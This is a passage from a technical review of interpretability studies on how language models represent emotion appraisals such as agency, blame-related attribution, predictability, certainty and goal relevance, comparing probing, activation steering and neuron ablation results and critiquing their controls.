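The combination results come from the paper's appendix, which gives the direction of each change. The main text doesn't mention that other-agency was lowered in the pride result, so readers could think that raising it produced pride. Tak and colleagues call the middle-layer shifts from changing predictability alone theoretically plausible, but they don't name the emotions.

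The pleasantness results are the least informative. If pleasantness is part of the emotional response, as Smith and Lazarus held, producing joy by raising it is close to steering the emotion itself. The other-agency results are more informative because guilt and anger are both unpleasant and differ mainly in who is responsible.

The writers' ratings barely predict the shift from joy to pride. On average, they rated others' responsibility almost the same for both emotions, so a probe trained on those ratings should barely separate them. The model may associate pride with one's own agency more strongly than the writers did. Filtering the texts could also explain the shift, if the remaining texts were more typical cases of pride.

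Fear is a less obvious result of lowering both pleasantness and other-agency. If no other person is responsible, the cause could be oneself, which suggests guilt, or circumstances, which suggest sadness at least as much as fear. Fear is easier to explain when the event is unpredictable, although Ellsworth and Smith found no link between uncertainty and fear. The model may be reproducing common beliefs about fear.

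Tak and colleagues chart how often the model gave each label but give no percentages in the text. These totals may not show which texts changed label. More anger labels might come from texts about guilt, as the theory predicts, or from texts about fear or joy. The paper charts which labels changed into which for pleasantness, but such a chart would be more useful for other-agency.

### Why early and late layers fail

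Tak and colleagues repeated the intervention at every layer. In the early layers, the labels changed, but often in the wrong direction, especially at high values of β. For example, raising pleasantness could reduce the share of joy and pride. In the late layers, the labels changed much less.

The paper offers two explanations for the results in the early layers. The middle layers may overwrite the change, or the linear structure may not have formed properly yet. Overwriting could explain why a change had no effect, but not why joy became less common. The second explanation fits better, because the early probes predicted the ratings poorly, so their weights may have had little to do with pleasantness. In these layers, the last token also has not yet received most of the emotional information in the text.

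The late-layer result has been attributed to the near-zero cosines between appraisal and emotion directions. But part of the reason may be that hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so the same β is a relatively smaller change in a late layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this problem by scaling every change to the length of the hidden state.

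Size is probably not the whole explanation, because steering directly towards an emotion worked in the later layers. Tak and colleagues did this by adding the emotion classifier's weights for a target such as anger. It had little effect in the early layers but became much more successful after layer 9, especially with a large β. The comparison isn't exact, since they changed three consecutive layers at once in this experiment.

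This pattern is consistent with appraisal theory, since changing an appraisal alters the answer only while the model is inferring an emotion, whereas changing the emotion also works afterwards. But Tak and colleagues may have been steering the emotion even when they changed the appraisal directions. If appraisal steering fails in the late layers because the appraisal directions no longer overlap with the emotion directions, it may succeed at layer 9 only because they still overlap there.

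### Did the intervention change an appraisal?

The invented example has this problem. Subtracting the weights for sadness from those for anger gives (0, 2), which points the same way as the cleaned other-agency direction, (0, 1). Adding that direction raises both the judgement that someone else is responsible and the preference for "anger" over "sadness", so we cannot tell from the change in the answer which of the two produced it.

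Tak and colleagues removed the overlap between appraisals, but not their overlap with emotions. They could have used the same formula to subtract from the other-agency direction whatever it shared with the emotion classifier's weights at layer 9. If the remainder still turned guilt into anger, the later layers would have to derive the emotion from something other than the emotion signal already present. If it had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because the subtraction might also have removed part of the appraisal.

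A simpler check would be to ask the model about the appraisal. Psychologists who try to change a participant's judgement usually also measure it to confirm that the manipulation worked. The researchers could add the other-agency direction, then ask who caused the event, how pleasant it was and whether the writer could have predicted it. Only the first answer should change. Tak and colleagues measured only the emotion label, so there is no evidence that the steered model would say somebody else was responsible.

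Another drawback of measuring only a choice from a fixed list is that steering may change which letter the model picks rather than which answer it favours. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They derived steering directions while the letters A, B and C stood for those three answers, then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions. Under all five new assignments, the effect followed the original letters more than the answers they had stood for. In one assignment, steering shifted the scores by 3.07 towards the letter that originally stood for the target answer, and by 0.97 away from the target answer itself.

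This result does not carry over directly to emotion words, because they have meanings of their own and the letters were arbitrary. When Gao and colleagues had the model judge actions as bad, acceptable or good, the effect followed the meaning more closely. They also found that the effect became tied to letters mainly in layers after the middle ones. Still, Tak and colleagues trained their probes at the token just before the answer, where the activations may already contain a preference for a particular word. They could test for this by replacing the emotion words with arbitrary codes, or by asking the model to describe the writer's feelings in a sentence.

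### Probe weights as steering directions

Steering with a probe's weights assumes that the direction that best reads a concept is also good for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested this assumption for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Sentiment, which they measured with positive and negative reviews, is closer to pleasantness than truthfulness is.

They compared a series of directions, ranging from the mean difference (the average hidden state for positive texts minus the average for negative ones) to a direction that also adjusts for how hidden states vary among texts with the same sentiment. This adjustment helps a probe because the probe can then give weight to numbers in the hidden state that carry no information about sentiment themselves but cancel out noise in numbers that do. Adding the same weights to a hidden state also changes those noise-cancelling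 numbers, and changing them may have little effect on sentiment.

To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for probing, and usually closer. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

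Regression weights like those of Tak and colleagues make a similar adjustment, so they are probably poor steering directions. When they find that changing an appraisal in a late layer has little effect, the model may still be using that appraisal, and the probe's weights may be a bad way to change it. A mean-difference direction would be easy to test. For other-agency, the researchers could subtract the average hidden state for low-rated texts from the average for high-rated texts, using only texts about a single emotion so that the difference would not include the emotion label.

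### Were random directions tested?

A large enough change to a model's activations will alter some answers, whatever the direction of the change. Researchers therefore often compare a steering direction with random directions of the same length. Tak and colleagues replaced activations with random numbers in their knockout experiments, but they don't report a comparison with random directions for appraisal steering.

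Their results partly substitute for this control. Raising other-agency produced anger, lowering it produced guilt, and changing the other appraisals had different effects. General disruption would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern, or to reverse it when β changes sign.

Random directions would also be a weak control, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given emotion direction, so adding it would hardly change the emotion scores directly. Almost any direction learned from emotional texts would change them more. A stronger control would be the direction from a probe for something that tends to accompany anger but isn't an appraisal, such as whether the text mentions another person. If adding that direction also changed the inferred emotion from guilt to anger, the evidence for the role of other-agency would be much weaker.

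Steering a model in random directions can also degrade its replies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that it reduced the variety of words by about a third. But the direction still mattered. When changes of equal size distorted the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 72 replies steered with three meaningful features lapsed into placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 steered at random.

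The same study shows that β needs checking over a wide range, because a label that describes a direction at one strength may be wrong at another. One feature seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI, which appeared in 87.5% of the model's unsteered replies to questions about its identity. Adding a moderate amount of the feature switched the replies to the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of producing more disclaimers, though only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. At the highest strength, the disclaimers disappeared altogether.

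Choi and Weber steered a model along an axis between joy and anger, which changed the tone of the generated text in the intended direction, according to three raters who did not know which texts were which. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity. A fixed list of labels would conceal this kind of breakdown, and both directions would have counted as successes, since one of the 13 labels always has the highest score even if the model can no longer produce a sensible sentence.

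*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses a design that addresses several of these problems and could be adapted for pleasantness. It derives its directions from 56 passages for each of four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. It removes the main directions in which neutral passages vary, keeps the steering strength low enough for the model to write coherently, and in some experiments uses random directions at right angles to one another as controls. It covers several open-weight models, but pleasantness is the only appraisal dimension it tests.

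### Does the model normally use appraisals?

Even if all these controls succeeded, and intervening on the other-agency direction changed the judgement of responsibility and then the emotion, the model might rarely use this route without intervention. It might normally infer fear directly from a phrase such as "came at me with a knife", but still respond to such an intervention.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this as a gap between a control handle and a variable the model computes with. Reliable steering shows only that the direction is a control handle. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work just as well, and steering may work through a shortcut the model does not normally take. They also did a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, and judged that about half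 could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

Tak and colleagues write that their results provide strong evidence that layer 9 "directly contributes to cognitive processes related to emotions", and they describe appraisals as the antecedents of emotions. This is inconsistent with their concession that appraisals may only correlate with emotions or follow from them.

If the judgement of responsibility comes after the emotion, changing only the judgement should not change the emotion. The steering results therefore count against this reversed order only if the researchers changed nothing else. If the other-agency direction overlaps with the anger direction, adding it would produce anger under either order. The concession is justified, because the experiment cannot settle the question without removing any overlap between the two directions.

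To test whether the model relies on an appraisal to infer emotion, researchers would have to remove that appraisal. At layer 9, they could remove the component of each hidden state along the other-agency direction and leave the rest unchanged. If the model normally relies on that information, it should start to confuse guilt with anger but still distinguish both from joy. Tak and colleagues' knockouts do not test this because they removed entire activations, including all the other information about the text that those activations held.

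### Removing neurons in RoBERTa

An earlier study by Li, Su and colleagues (2023), *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, came closer to this design. It used RoBERTa, an older kind of model that learned language by filling in missing words. For each of 27 emotions, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a Reddit comment expressed that emotion. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained a separate prompt for each emotion, made of artificial tokens instead of readable words. Accuracy ranged from 68% for realization to 96% for gratitude.

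People rated the 27 emotions on 14 attributes: pleasantness, arousal, resemblance to six facial expressions, and six appraisals. For each of the 36,864 neurons whose activations they recorded, the researchers compared how differently the neuron responded to the prompts for each pair of emotions with how differently people had rated the two emotions on an attribute. If these patterns matched, the neuron counted as relevant to that attribute. Every layer contained relevant neurons for all 14 attributes, and the most relevant neurons for different attributes overlapped little.

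Li and colleagues then set the 1,500 to 6,000 most relevant neurons for an attribute to zero while the model performed the tasks, and did the same with equal numbers of random neurons as a control. Accuracy fell further when they removed the relevant neurons, and the difference was largest at 4,000 neurons, about 11% of the total. Removing the relevant neurons had a significant effect for 12 of the 14 attributes, for at least some numbers of neurons. The exceptions were resemblance to a disgusted face and "self-relativity", one of the six appraisals. The attributes that mattered more to the model's performance also tended to matter more in people's judgements of how similar the emotions are, with an average correlation of 0.47.

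Unlike the steering experiment, this provides evidence of necessity. It also includes a random control, but the control matched only the number of neurons removed. The relevant neurons responded differently to different emotions, so removing them might impair the tasks even if the model did not use the attribute itself. A better control would remove neurons that distinguish emotions equally well but do not match any appraisal.

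The damage also did not clearly differ between tasks. If the neurons for an appraisal encoded a judgement about responsibility, for example, losing them should harm the recognition of guilt and anger more than surprise. Li and colleagues found no significant evidence that the 27 tasks formed groups that depended more or less on an attribute, but they tested only for distinct clusters and could have missed gradual differences.

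The ratings described emotion concepts rather than particular events, so a neuron could match them by encoding what anger is usually like, without representing who caused the event in a given comment. Li and colleagues set out to study knowledge of emotion concepts. Their results support the view that RoBERTa uses this knowledge, but do not show that the model appraises each situation and then derives the emotion.

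The spread of relevant neurons over all of RoBERTa's layers does not necessarily conflict with the narrow band in Llama 3.2 1B, because the two studies measured different things. RoBERTa can also use words on both sides of a token, and Li and colleagues recorded its neurons while it processed the prompts without any comment attached.

### Tracing the effect through the appraisal

Another approach would be to measure the appraisal and the emotion in the same run and test whether the appraisal accounts for the change in the emotion. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses this kind of mediation analysis to study why steering a model's confidence changes how often it declines to answer. Steering might shift confidence away from declining and toward the possible answers, or it might change how much confidence the model requires before answering. The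 analysis measures both and estimates how much of the effect each accounts for.

For the gate story, the researchers would add the other-agency direction at layer 9 and record both the model's judgement of who was responsible and the score for "anger". If the anger score rises because the judgement changes, it should rise only slightly in texts where the judgement hardly changed. That result would not prove that one caused the other, because a third signal could affect both, but it would rule out the emotion changing while the judgement stays the same.

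Researchers can also change the appraisal in the text, as Sun and colleagues did when they swapped a narrator's explanation for an observer's. A reader can check what the new text implies about responsibility or control, which is impossible with a list of 2,048 numbers. Combining the two methods would be more informative than using either alone. If replacing the wind with the neighbour moves the hidden state along the other-agency direction, researchers can measure the distance and choose β to match. If a change of that size is enough to alter the label, the steering would at least resemble something that happens when the model processes ordinary text. If the label changes only when the shift is ten times larger, the intervention is probably putting the model into states that no text produces.

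### Larger models and replications

Tak and colleagues published their study in July 2025, and no later work appears to have repeated the appraisal steering. They report steering results only for Llama 3.2 1B, so it is unknown whether these hold in their other nine models, let alone in much larger ones.

Steering emotion directly has been more widely successful. Reichman and colleagues trained a module to shift three models' internal representation of a text towards a chosen emotion. For most emotions, the models then classified more than 80% of texts as the target emotion, in English and in other languages, with little loss of the original meaning. Llama 3.1 8B was most often the easiest of the three to steer. These results make it plausible that appraisal steering would also work in larger models, but they do not test this, because the module learned from emotion labels.

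The nearest follow-up is *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026), the later version of the study that used sparse autoencoders to trace emotion features. It covered seven models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, and its data included crowd-enVENT. Shu, Singh and ElSherief switched off the features for an emotion, and they also copied features from a text about one emotion into a text about another to test whether the features were enough to change the answer. Fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust was spread over many weak ones that often activated together with features for anger.

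Shu and colleagues selected features for their effect on emotion words, so they did not test appraisals. Some of these features may still reflect appraisals. In some models, the features for joy divided into one group for social occasions and another for achievements and rewards, which resembles the distinction between joy and pride. With little adaptation, their method could be used to search for features that track who caused an event, then switch them off and transfer them between texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies responsibility and blame starting from the appraisals themselves, including intention, foreknowledge and controllability.

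## Agency, control, certainty and goal relevance compared

Tak and colleagues steered pleasantness, other-agency and predictability in one small model. Evidence on the other dimensions comes from different models and tasks, and some of it shows only that a probe can read a dimension from the activations, not that altering the dimension changes the output.

In October 2026 Yu, Kong and colleagues published *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, the most detailed test of judgements related to agency and control. They studied how models assign responsibility and blame, and searched the models' activations for five considerations that psychologists say affect how responsible we hold a person for a bad outcome. The table applies them to the neighbour who opened the gate.

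| Dimension | What it asks about a person | When it would apply to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did they perform the action deliberately? | They meant to open the gate |
| Voluntariness | Did they act free of orders and pressure? | Nobody was shouting at them to open it |
| Foreknowledge | Did they know, or should they have known, that harm could follow? | They had seen the dog in the garden |
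| Controllability | Did they have the practical means to prevent the harm? | They could have held the dog by its collar |
| Obligation | Did they have a duty to prevent the harm? | They had agreed to look after the dog |

Intention here applies to the action, not its result. A neighbour who opens the gate on purpose has acted intentionally, even if they did not mean to let the dog out.

### How attribution differs from appraisal

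Yu and colleagues treat the cause of an event as given in the scenario and ask about people who are already involved. They never compare a person with an impersonal cause such as the wind, so their five dimensions add detail to agency without measuring it.

Controllability is closer to its counterpart in appraisal theory, but narrower. Weiner defines it by whether someone could have acted otherwise, while Yu and colleagues count only practical means, skills and opportunities, and place the ability to foresee the harm under foreknowledge. Their controllability also applies to the person being judged, whereas "own control" in crowd-enVENT is the writer's influence over an event in their own life.

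The output in this study is also different. It is a judgement of responsibility, whereas in crowd-enVENT responsibility is one of the ratings that might help a model name an emotion. Smith and Lazarus hold that blaming someone else produces anger, so on their account the study examines a step that comes before the emotion. But it includes no question about what anyone feels, and a model could assign heavy blame to the neighbour and still infer that the narrator is sad.

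### The questions and the models' answers

Yu and colleagues wrote vignettes about eight kinds of situation from psychological research, including a drowning, a food allergy and a laboratory accident. In one vignette, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader knows about the workers and could choose the other building, but orders a strike on A anyway. A soldier, last in the chain of command, also knows about the workers but is acting under orders. The remaining scenarios are shortened versions of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong.

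For each person, one question asks how responsible they are and another asks how much blame they deserve, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the possible answers. Two social psychologists answered all 8,800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, without seeing how the researchers had labelled the five dimensions. The researchers kept only the 7,639 questions (86.8%) on which the two agreed, 4,776 about the vignettes and 2,863 about the Reddit stories. This probably removed some of the cases on which thoughtful people disagree.

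The best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, matched the psychologists on 58% of the questions. Yu and colleagues then examined the activations of five smaller models. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B matched the psychologists on about 42 to 48% of questions, depending on whether the question concerned responsibility or blame. Llama 3.1 8B matched them on 33 to 38%, and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B on 25 to 29%. Llama 3.2 1B, the model in which Tak and colleagues steered appraisals, matched them on only about 14 to 16%, which is worse than guessing at random among the four answers. It could also barely rank the people in a vignette by how much blame they deserved.

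### Reading the five dimensions out

The probes estimate the probability that a dimension applies to a person:

p = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the model's hidden state just before it answers, w and b are the trained weights and constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on cases where the dimension applies and on cases where it does not, so guessing gives 50%.

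For the vignettes, Yu and colleagues trained each probe on seven kinds of situation and tested it on the eighth. For example, the training data for a probe tested on drownings included no drownings, so the probe could not score well by relying on patterns specific to them. This is a harder test than the random split they used for the Reddit stories.

Intention and obligation were the easiest to read out, with scores approaching 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models. Scores for foreknowledge were lower, particularly in the two smallest models, and those for voluntariness and controllability varied by model. Scores generally rose from the early to the middle layers and stayed high, though some fell slightly near the output.

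The researchers compared the probes with classifiers that were given only short strings of characters from the scenario. The probes did better at most layers in Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models. Their advantage was less consistent in Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, so the wording of the scenario may account for more of what the probes detected in those two models.

The probes may also have used the models' own reasoning as a shortcut. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and may already have written something like "the soldier was only following orders" by the time the researchers recorded the hidden state. The character-based classifiers did not see this reasoning, so they can't rule this out. But Yu and colleagues also trained probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Averaged over models, dimensions and layers, these probes scored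 73.8%, compared with 71.1% just before the answer, so the information was evidently available before the reasoning began.

The score for obligation calls for more caution than the score for intention. In every group of vignettes, the researchers fixed who had an obligation according to people's roles, such as parent or supervisor. A probe could therefore do well on a new situation by recognising who was in charge. Role recognition can't fully explain the score, because roles also fixed voluntariness, which the probes recovered less reliably. The intention score is less open to this problem, since intention varied independently of role in most of the vignettes.

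### Moving the judgement

Yu and colleagues tested whether the dimensions affect the answer by steering the models in nearly the same way as Tak and colleagues. They first removed most of the overlap between each probe's direction and the directions of the other four probes. They then added a multiple of the resulting direction (8 in their main test) to the hidden state just before the answer, or subtracted it.

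They converted the four answers to numbers from 0 for "no" to 3 for "high", and calculated

Δ = η × (steered answer − comparison answer)

where η is +1 if they added the direction and −1 if they subtracted it. Suppose a model originally assigns the neighbour "medium" blame, which is 2. If adding the intention direction changes the answer to "high", then Δ = 1 × (3 − 2) = 1. If subtracting it changes the answer to "low", then Δ = −1 × (1 − 2) = 1. Both values are positive, as the theory predicts, so the question counts as a success. If subtracting the direction had left the answer at "medium", Δ would have been 0 and the question would have counted as a failure, even though adding the direction worked. When the original answer was "no" or "high", the researchers tested only the direction in which it could still move.

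For every question, the steered answer was compared with the unsteered answer, the answer after adding a random direction of the same length, and the answer after adding a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. A dimension passed only if significantly more than half of the questions were successes in all three comparisons. The shuffled-label control is stricter than the random direction because it also shows what the fitting procedure produces when there is nothing to learn.

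Five dimensions, five models and two judgements (responsibility and blame) gave 50 tests at each depth. Of these, 33 passed at 60% of the way through the models, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed all 20 of their tests at 60% depth and again at 80%. The other three dimensions passed 13 of their 30 tests at 60% depth.

Foreknowledge affected both judgements in the two Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Voluntariness passed at some middle layer in every model. Controllability passed least often, and only at isolated layers. The criterion is so strict that a direction that moved 45% of the answers correctly would fail, which means a failed test doesn't show that a dimension has no influence.

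In Llama 3.2 1B, 60% depth is layer 9, which is also where Tak and colleagues' appraisal steering worked best. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different texts, labels and outputs, but layer 9 may just be a good place to change this model's answers to many kinds of question. The results differ in the late layers, where appraisal steering had little effect but several of the attribution effects in this model persisted to the final layer.

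### What the blame results establish

As in Tak and colleagues' experiment, the directions may still overlap with the answer. People who act deliberately or neglect a duty usually deserve more blame, so a direction that separates them from other people may partly be a direction for the answer "high". Neither experimental control addresses this. A better comparison would be a direction for something that tends to increase blame but isn't one of the five dimensions, such as how badly someone was hurt.

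Steering at the last token of the prompt is a partial check, because the change must persist through all of the model's written reasoning to affect the answer. Yu and colleagues still found effects in several models, especially the Llama models, but the effects were uneven across dimensions and layers. So at least some of the influence is not limited to the moment when the model chooses a word.

Llama 3.2 1B shows why readout, steering and normal use must be distinguished. Probes recovered attribution dimensions from its activations, and steering along intention and obligation moved its answers in the predicted direction. Yet its unsteered judgements bore almost no relation to those of the psychologists. The model apparently contained relevant information that could affect its answers, but it did not normally use that information to make sensible judgements.

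The result for controllability is the most puzzling. In Weiner's theory, controllability is a condition for holding someone responsible. Yu and colleagues also draw on a theory by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which people judge unintended harm by asking whether the person should have prevented it and whether they could have. Most of the vignettes describe accidents and mistakes, so obligation and controllability should both matter. But of the two, only obligation had a consistent effect when steered.

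One explanation is that models give too little weight to whether a person could have prevented the harm. Another is that the probes measured controllability badly. The vignettes about people with no special ties supply 73% of the vignette questions, and in them roles fixed controllability along with obligation and voluntariness. If controllability usually occurred together with the other dimensions, subtracting their directions may have removed much of the controllability direction and left mostly noise. Scenarios that vary only controllability would help to decide between these explanations.

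There is better evidence that models encode the control that typically goes with an emotion than that they encode whether someone could have controlled a particular event. When Li and colleagues switched off the neurons in RoBERTa that best matched human ratings of the control typical of each emotion, the model became worse at recognising emotions.

The main internal evidence for agency itself is still the other-agency steering in Llama 3.2 1B, which moved answers between guilt and anger. Behavioural results give some reason to doubt that every model uses agency well. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) varied the emotion of a person in a situation with a choice between cooperating and defecting, and asked models to rate that person's appraisals. All the models associated the emotions with how far events helped the person's goals. But Llama 3's ratings of who was accountable, the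 person or someone else, did not differ reliably across the six emotions. The paper concludes that Llama 3 does not recognise these differences, but a non-significant result from 150 answers is not enough to support that conclusion.

Researchers could next test whether blame affects emotion by steering Llama 3.2 1B along the intention direction while it reads the gate story, then asking how much the neighbour is to blame and what the narrator feels. If blame rises and the inferred emotion changes from sadness to anger, the result would link the two studies. If only the blame changes, the model may handle the two questions separately.

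### Three meanings of certainty

Appraisal researchers distinguish a person's certainty from the predictability of an event. Language model researchers also use "certainty" or "confidence" in a third sense, to mean how sure a model is of its own answer.

A person's certainty about what is happening, the predictability of the event, and a model's confidence about the person's emotion can all vary separately. Suppose a vet tells a woman that her healthy young dog has died of sudden heart failure. She is certain about what happened, although she could not have predicted it, and a model may assign a high probability to "sadness". Now suppose her old dog has been ill for months and she is waiting for a test result. She is uncertain about the result, although bad news would not surprise her, and a model might assign similar probabilities to "fear" and "sadness".

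No published study appears to have trained a probe on ratings of a character's certainty. Crowd-enVENT has no such ratings, and Sun and colleagues collected some for CAREBench but tested only the models' answers. Yu and colleagues' closest measure is foreknowledge, but it also applies to people who should have known better. A careless neighbour who was sure the dog was indoors could still count as having foreknowledge.

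Predictability has more support. Lowering it while raising pleasantness in Llama 3.2 1B replaced pride with surprise, and Li and colleagues found that RoBERTa recognised emotions less accurately without the neurons for expectedness. Both results concern whether an event was foreseeable, so they don't show that a model tracks whether the woman at the vet's is still unsure.

A model's confidence is the easiest of the three to measure, because it can be calculated from the probabilities of the possible answers. The usual measure is entropy:

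H = −Σ p log₂ p

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) defines an appraisal of certainty for artificial agents that learn by trial and error, under which lower entropy in the agent's choice of actions means greater certainty. This makes sense for an agent choosing its own next move. When a model reads about someone else, however, entropy measures the model's confidence in its answer. If the model gives "sadness" a probability of 0.9 and "fear" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, and the model is less confident. That entropy reflects how hard the question is, and the person in the text may have no doubt at all.

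*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that used a model's hidden states to recover its confidence about whether it knows an answer. A probe for a character's certainty could learn to detect this confidence instead, because texts about people in doubt are often ambiguous and the model may be unsure how to label them. Tak and colleagues' rule of keeping only texts the model labels correctly would remove some of the hardest cases, but a model can be unsure and still be right. A better safeguard would be to compare certain and uncertain characters in texts where the model's answers have the same entropy.

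### Goal relevance

Almost every appraisal theory starts with whether an event matters to the person's goals, but there is very little direct evidence about how language models represent this. Crowd-enVENT already contains the ratings needed for a probe. Tak and colleagues list both goal relevance and goal support among the corpus's dimensions, but they analyzed only some of the dimensions and steered neither of these two. Goal relevance would be the better one to test because goal support is hard to separate from pleasantness.

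Shou and Guan's jealousy study comes close to covering goal relevance, but it considers only how important an event is to a person's self-image. Events can matter for other reasons, such as when a person is afraid of losing their home.

The behavioural evidence is more favourable. When Sun and colleagues replaced a narrator's explanation with an observer's, the changes in the models' emotion labels matched the human differences best for general relevance and goal congruence. This suggests that models respond to written information about what matters to a person. The evidence for relevance may rest on few stories, however, because a swap required the narrator and observer to disagree, and nearly all narrators said their situation mattered to them.

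The closest thing to an intervention on goal relevance had no significant effect. Li and colleagues had 299 people recall an emotional event and rate it on 38 items, then reduced the items to six appraisals, including self-relatedness. They found neurons in RoBERTa that matched the self-relatedness ratings, but switching these off did not lower the model's accuracy significantly more than switching off random neurons. RoBERTa's performance did depend on the neurons for relatedness to others. Among people, however, self-relatedness helped explain which emotions they considered similar, and relatedness to others did not.

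Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of self-relevance may need to be combined with other kinds of experience before it becomes useful. Other explanations are possible. RoBERTa may store the same information elsewhere, so removing some of the neurons would do little harm. The tasks may also have been unsuitable. Each concerned one particular emotion, but whether an event matters to someone does more to determine whether they feel anything than which emotion they feel. "Related to oneself" is also not the same as "important to one's goals". I may care a great deal about my neighbour's exam if I taught them, even though the exam has little to do with me.

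Researchers also need a definition that separates relevance from success. The study of trial-and-error agents defines both motivational relevance and goal congruence by how close the agent is to its goal, using two different measures of distance. Under that definition, an event that moves the agent far from its goal scores low on relevance, although it would count as highly relevant and harmful in appraisal theory.

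A simple pair of sentences could test relevance in a language model:

- The river flooded the field the day before I sold it.
- The river flooded the field the day after I sold it.

The sentences describe the same flood and differ by only one word, but the flood probably matters much more to the narrator in the first. A relevance probe should rate that sentence higher. The test would also need good events, such as finding oil under the field, to separate relevance from harm.

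### The evidence for each dimension

The table leaves out a model's confidence in its own answer because that confidence is not an appraisal by the person in the text. "Five models" means Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B.

| Dimension | Can it be read out? | Does altering it change the output? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (others' responsibility) | Yes, with scores levelling off by layer 10 (Tak and colleagues) | Yes, it shifts answers between guilt and anger, but possibly by steering the emotion directly | Llama 3.2 1B |
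| Intention | Yes, approaching 90% in the three larger models (Yu and colleagues) | Yes, for responsibility and blame in every model | Five models |
| Obligation | Yes, approaching 90% in the three larger models, perhaps helped by people's roles | Yes, for responsibility and blame in every model | Five models |
| Voluntariness | Varies by model | In every model, but only at some middle layers | Five models |
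| Foreknowledge | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | For both judgements in the Llama models, only for responsibility in the Qwen models | Five models |
| Controllability of a harm | Varies by model | Rarely, at isolated layers | Five models |
| Control typical of an emotion | Yes, some neurons match human ratings (Li and colleagues) | Yes, removing those neurons lowers accuracy | RoBERTa |
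| Predictability | Yes, with probes in Llama and matching neurons in RoBERTa | Yes, by steering in Llama and by removing neurons in RoBERTa | Llama 3.2 1B, RoBERTa |
| A character's certainty | No direct test known | No direct test known | None known |
| Goal relevance | Only indirectly, through neurons that match self-relatedness | No significant effect of removing those neurons | RoBERTa |

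## Whose emotion the activations describe

The probes and interventions compared above return a value, such as low control, but don't show who it applies to. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My neighbour is furious because I left her gate open and the dog got out. What should I say to her?" The neighbour, who appears only in the text, is angry because someone else caused the harm. The user probably feels guilty. The assistant, the character whose replies the model writes, may seem concerned. The model produces the representations of all three, and whether any of them describes the model itself is a separate question.

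Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in a novel. An author can write a terrified character without being terrified, so evidence about the assistant's emotion is not automatically evidence about the model.

A state such as fear can also be present in a system's activations without appearing in the assistant's account of itself. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added directions for pain, sadness and fear to models' activations. In a five-way test, the added state could be identified in 94 to 100% of cases, compared with 33 to 56% from the text alone. Yet the models hardly ever reported it. The most frequent positive report came from a Llama model, which answered "a non-emotional push" in 15 of 120 trials with the fear direction present and in 20 of 120 trials with only the text.

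### The appraisal experiments concern narrators

Tak and colleagues studied the emotions of people in texts, since human narrators supplied the descriptions and the ratings. A probe for "own control" therefore predicts how much control the narrator had. Raising other-agency means representing someone other than the narrator as the cause, but the model still names the narrator's emotion.

The other studies of appraisals inside models have the same limit. Yu and colleagues asked about people in vignettes, and Shou and Guan asked about characters in invented scenarios. The RoBERTa study tested for knowledge of what each emotion is usually like, rather than what any particular person feels.

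Addressing the model as "you" does not establish whose emotion its activations describe. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, people and models answered the same questions about everyday events. The event descriptions began "Imagine that you recently..." and named the emotion the respondent was supposed to have felt. A model can answer by rating an imagined human's experience. The study recorded only answers, so it cannot show whether the model's activations differ from those it has when the prompt describes another person.

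### Vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the assistant's emotions differently from the user's. They had a model write dialogues of six to ten exchanges between a person and an AI, and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, such as excitement for the person and melancholy for the AI. The dialogues had to convey these emotions through word choice and tone, without naming them. The researchers then reformatted the dialogues as conversations between a user and the assistant.

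Because the user's and assistant's emotions varied independently, the researchers could separate whose emotion it was from who was speaking. For anger, they derived one vector from the user's turns in dialogues with an angry user and another from the assistant's turns in the same dialogues. Dialogues with an angry assistant gave two more, for a total of four vectors for each emotion.

| | Activations from the user's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
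|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

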